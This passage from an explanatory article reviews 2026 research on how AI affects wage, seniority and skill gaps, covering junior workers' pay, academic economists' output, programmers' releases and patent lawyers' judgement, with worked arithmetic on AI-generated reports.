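Azar and colleagues also found that workers in exposed occupations moved directly to another employer less often, by 2.8 percentage points a year. When people have fewer good offers elsewhere, their employer has less reason to raise their pay, even if AI has made them more productive.

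The payroll data do not show the same fall in juniors' pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious link between exposure and young workers' starting pay, and concluded that firms had adjusted employment instead of base pay. Their figures come directly from payrolls, whereas Azar and colleagues partly estimated starting pay from job advertisements, salary websites and visa applications. But the payroll figures cover a wider range of industries and leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. The official data support a fall in exposed occupations' relative pay but do not separate juniors from seniors, so the growing pay gap between juniors and seniors is less certain than that fall.

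None of these studies measures workers' ability or estimates how AI has changed the pay gap between graduates and non-graduates. The payroll data give only limited evidence about education. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the jobs most exposed to AI lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, and this difference extended to workers as old as 30. Experience may therefore protect non-graduates less than it protects graduates. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, reports that unemployment among new American graduates has also risen, by 1.6 percentage points in three years to 5.6% in early 2026.

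### Economists with and without assistants

AI narrowed the output gap between academic economists with and without research assistants, but may have widened the gap between senior and junior economists. Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang studied academic economists' working papers and journal articles and surveyed 227 economists, according to EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026). They found that greater exposure to AI was associated with both changes. After ChatGPT's release, economists without assistants also published a larger share of their papers in leading journals.

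The seniority gap grew even though junior economists used AI more. Jiang and Wang suggest that AI speeds up the execution of research, such as cleaning data and writing code. This helps a researcher who has nobody else to do that work, but it may help a senior economist even more if they have many good ideas and too little time to pursue them. In their model, gaps can also narrow at first and widen later, as AI gets better at the conceptual part of research.

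By contrast, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) found that social scientists who adopted generative AI published more, and that early-career researchers gained most. Jiang and Wang found only weak evidence that AI raised economists' average output of working papers, so their comparisons between groups need confirmation. Publications affect academics' pay and promotion, but neither study measures pay.

AI does not yet seem to have replaced research assistants. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) finds that the average number of assistants economists thanked per paper dipped in 2023, then rose above its 2022 level by 2025. Economists thanked more assistants on papers where they disclosed using AI than on their other papers. But they may use both AI and more assistants on their more ambitious projects. The count also misses assistants on projects that never became papers.

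### From more code to more software

Even a large gain on one task may add little to what a firm sells. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise by as much. Before releasing a program, people have to decide what it should do, review the code, test it and fix what fails.

A rough calculation shows how the gain could shrink. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, coding was 36% of the work on a release, and everything else takes as long as before, a release takes

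0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of the time it used to, so programmers can produce about 30% more releases.

The same arithmetic limits how far AI can close gaps in ability. Suppose one programmer needs 100 hours for a release and another needs 200, and each spends 36% of that time on coding. If AI lets both finish the coding in 13 hours, their totals fall to 77 and 141 hours. The faster programmer's lead in releases produced shrinks from 100% to 83%, even though AI has removed the whole difference in coding time.

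Gains need not shrink this much if AI helps with most of a business at once. In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into the software its sellers use to run their shops. Small sellers who adopted it increased their monthly sales by 51.6%, and the smallest had the largest percentage gains. These sellers also needed less staff time per order, so higher sales did not necessarily mean higher pay for their employees.

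### When AI finishes the whole job

When an AI agent does the whole job, people are left mainly with choosing and checking its work. In Denmark in 2024, some chatbot users already reported new tasks such as checking the quality of AI's output. About 8% of users had taken on new tasks of some kind at workplaces that did not promote AI, compared with 17% at workplaces that did.

Back at the invented agency, suppose agents now write all the reports, and one person can check 20 a day. A fifth of the reports contain a mistake that would cost the agency $300. A senior catches nine mistakes in ten and a junior catches half, so the mistakes they miss cost

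senior: 20 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $300 = $120 a day,

junior: 20 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $300 = $600 a day.

The senior is worth $480 a day more than the junior, compared with $100 when both wrote their own reports. And because three people can check all 50 reports, the agency has little reason to employ anyone but its best checkers. But if only 2% of the agents' reports contained a mistake, the senior would be worth only $48 a day more than the junior, less than when both wrote their own.

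Using AI to produce work may not teach people to judge it well. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, describes a trial that David Autor and six Google employees ran with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Two thirds, chosen at random, could use an AI tool to draft patents. After 90 days, access to the tool had raised the quality of drafts by 0.38 standard deviations. The researchers then tested the lawyers' judgement without the tool. On average, those with at least seven years' experience had improved, but the juniors had not.

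Based on this evidence, Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" and argues that only lawyers who already understood the work well could learn more from the tool. Google made the tool and paid for the study. Three months is also a short time in a legal career, so juniors might catch up later. If they don't, firms that use AI for drafting will have to find another way to train the people who check the drafts.
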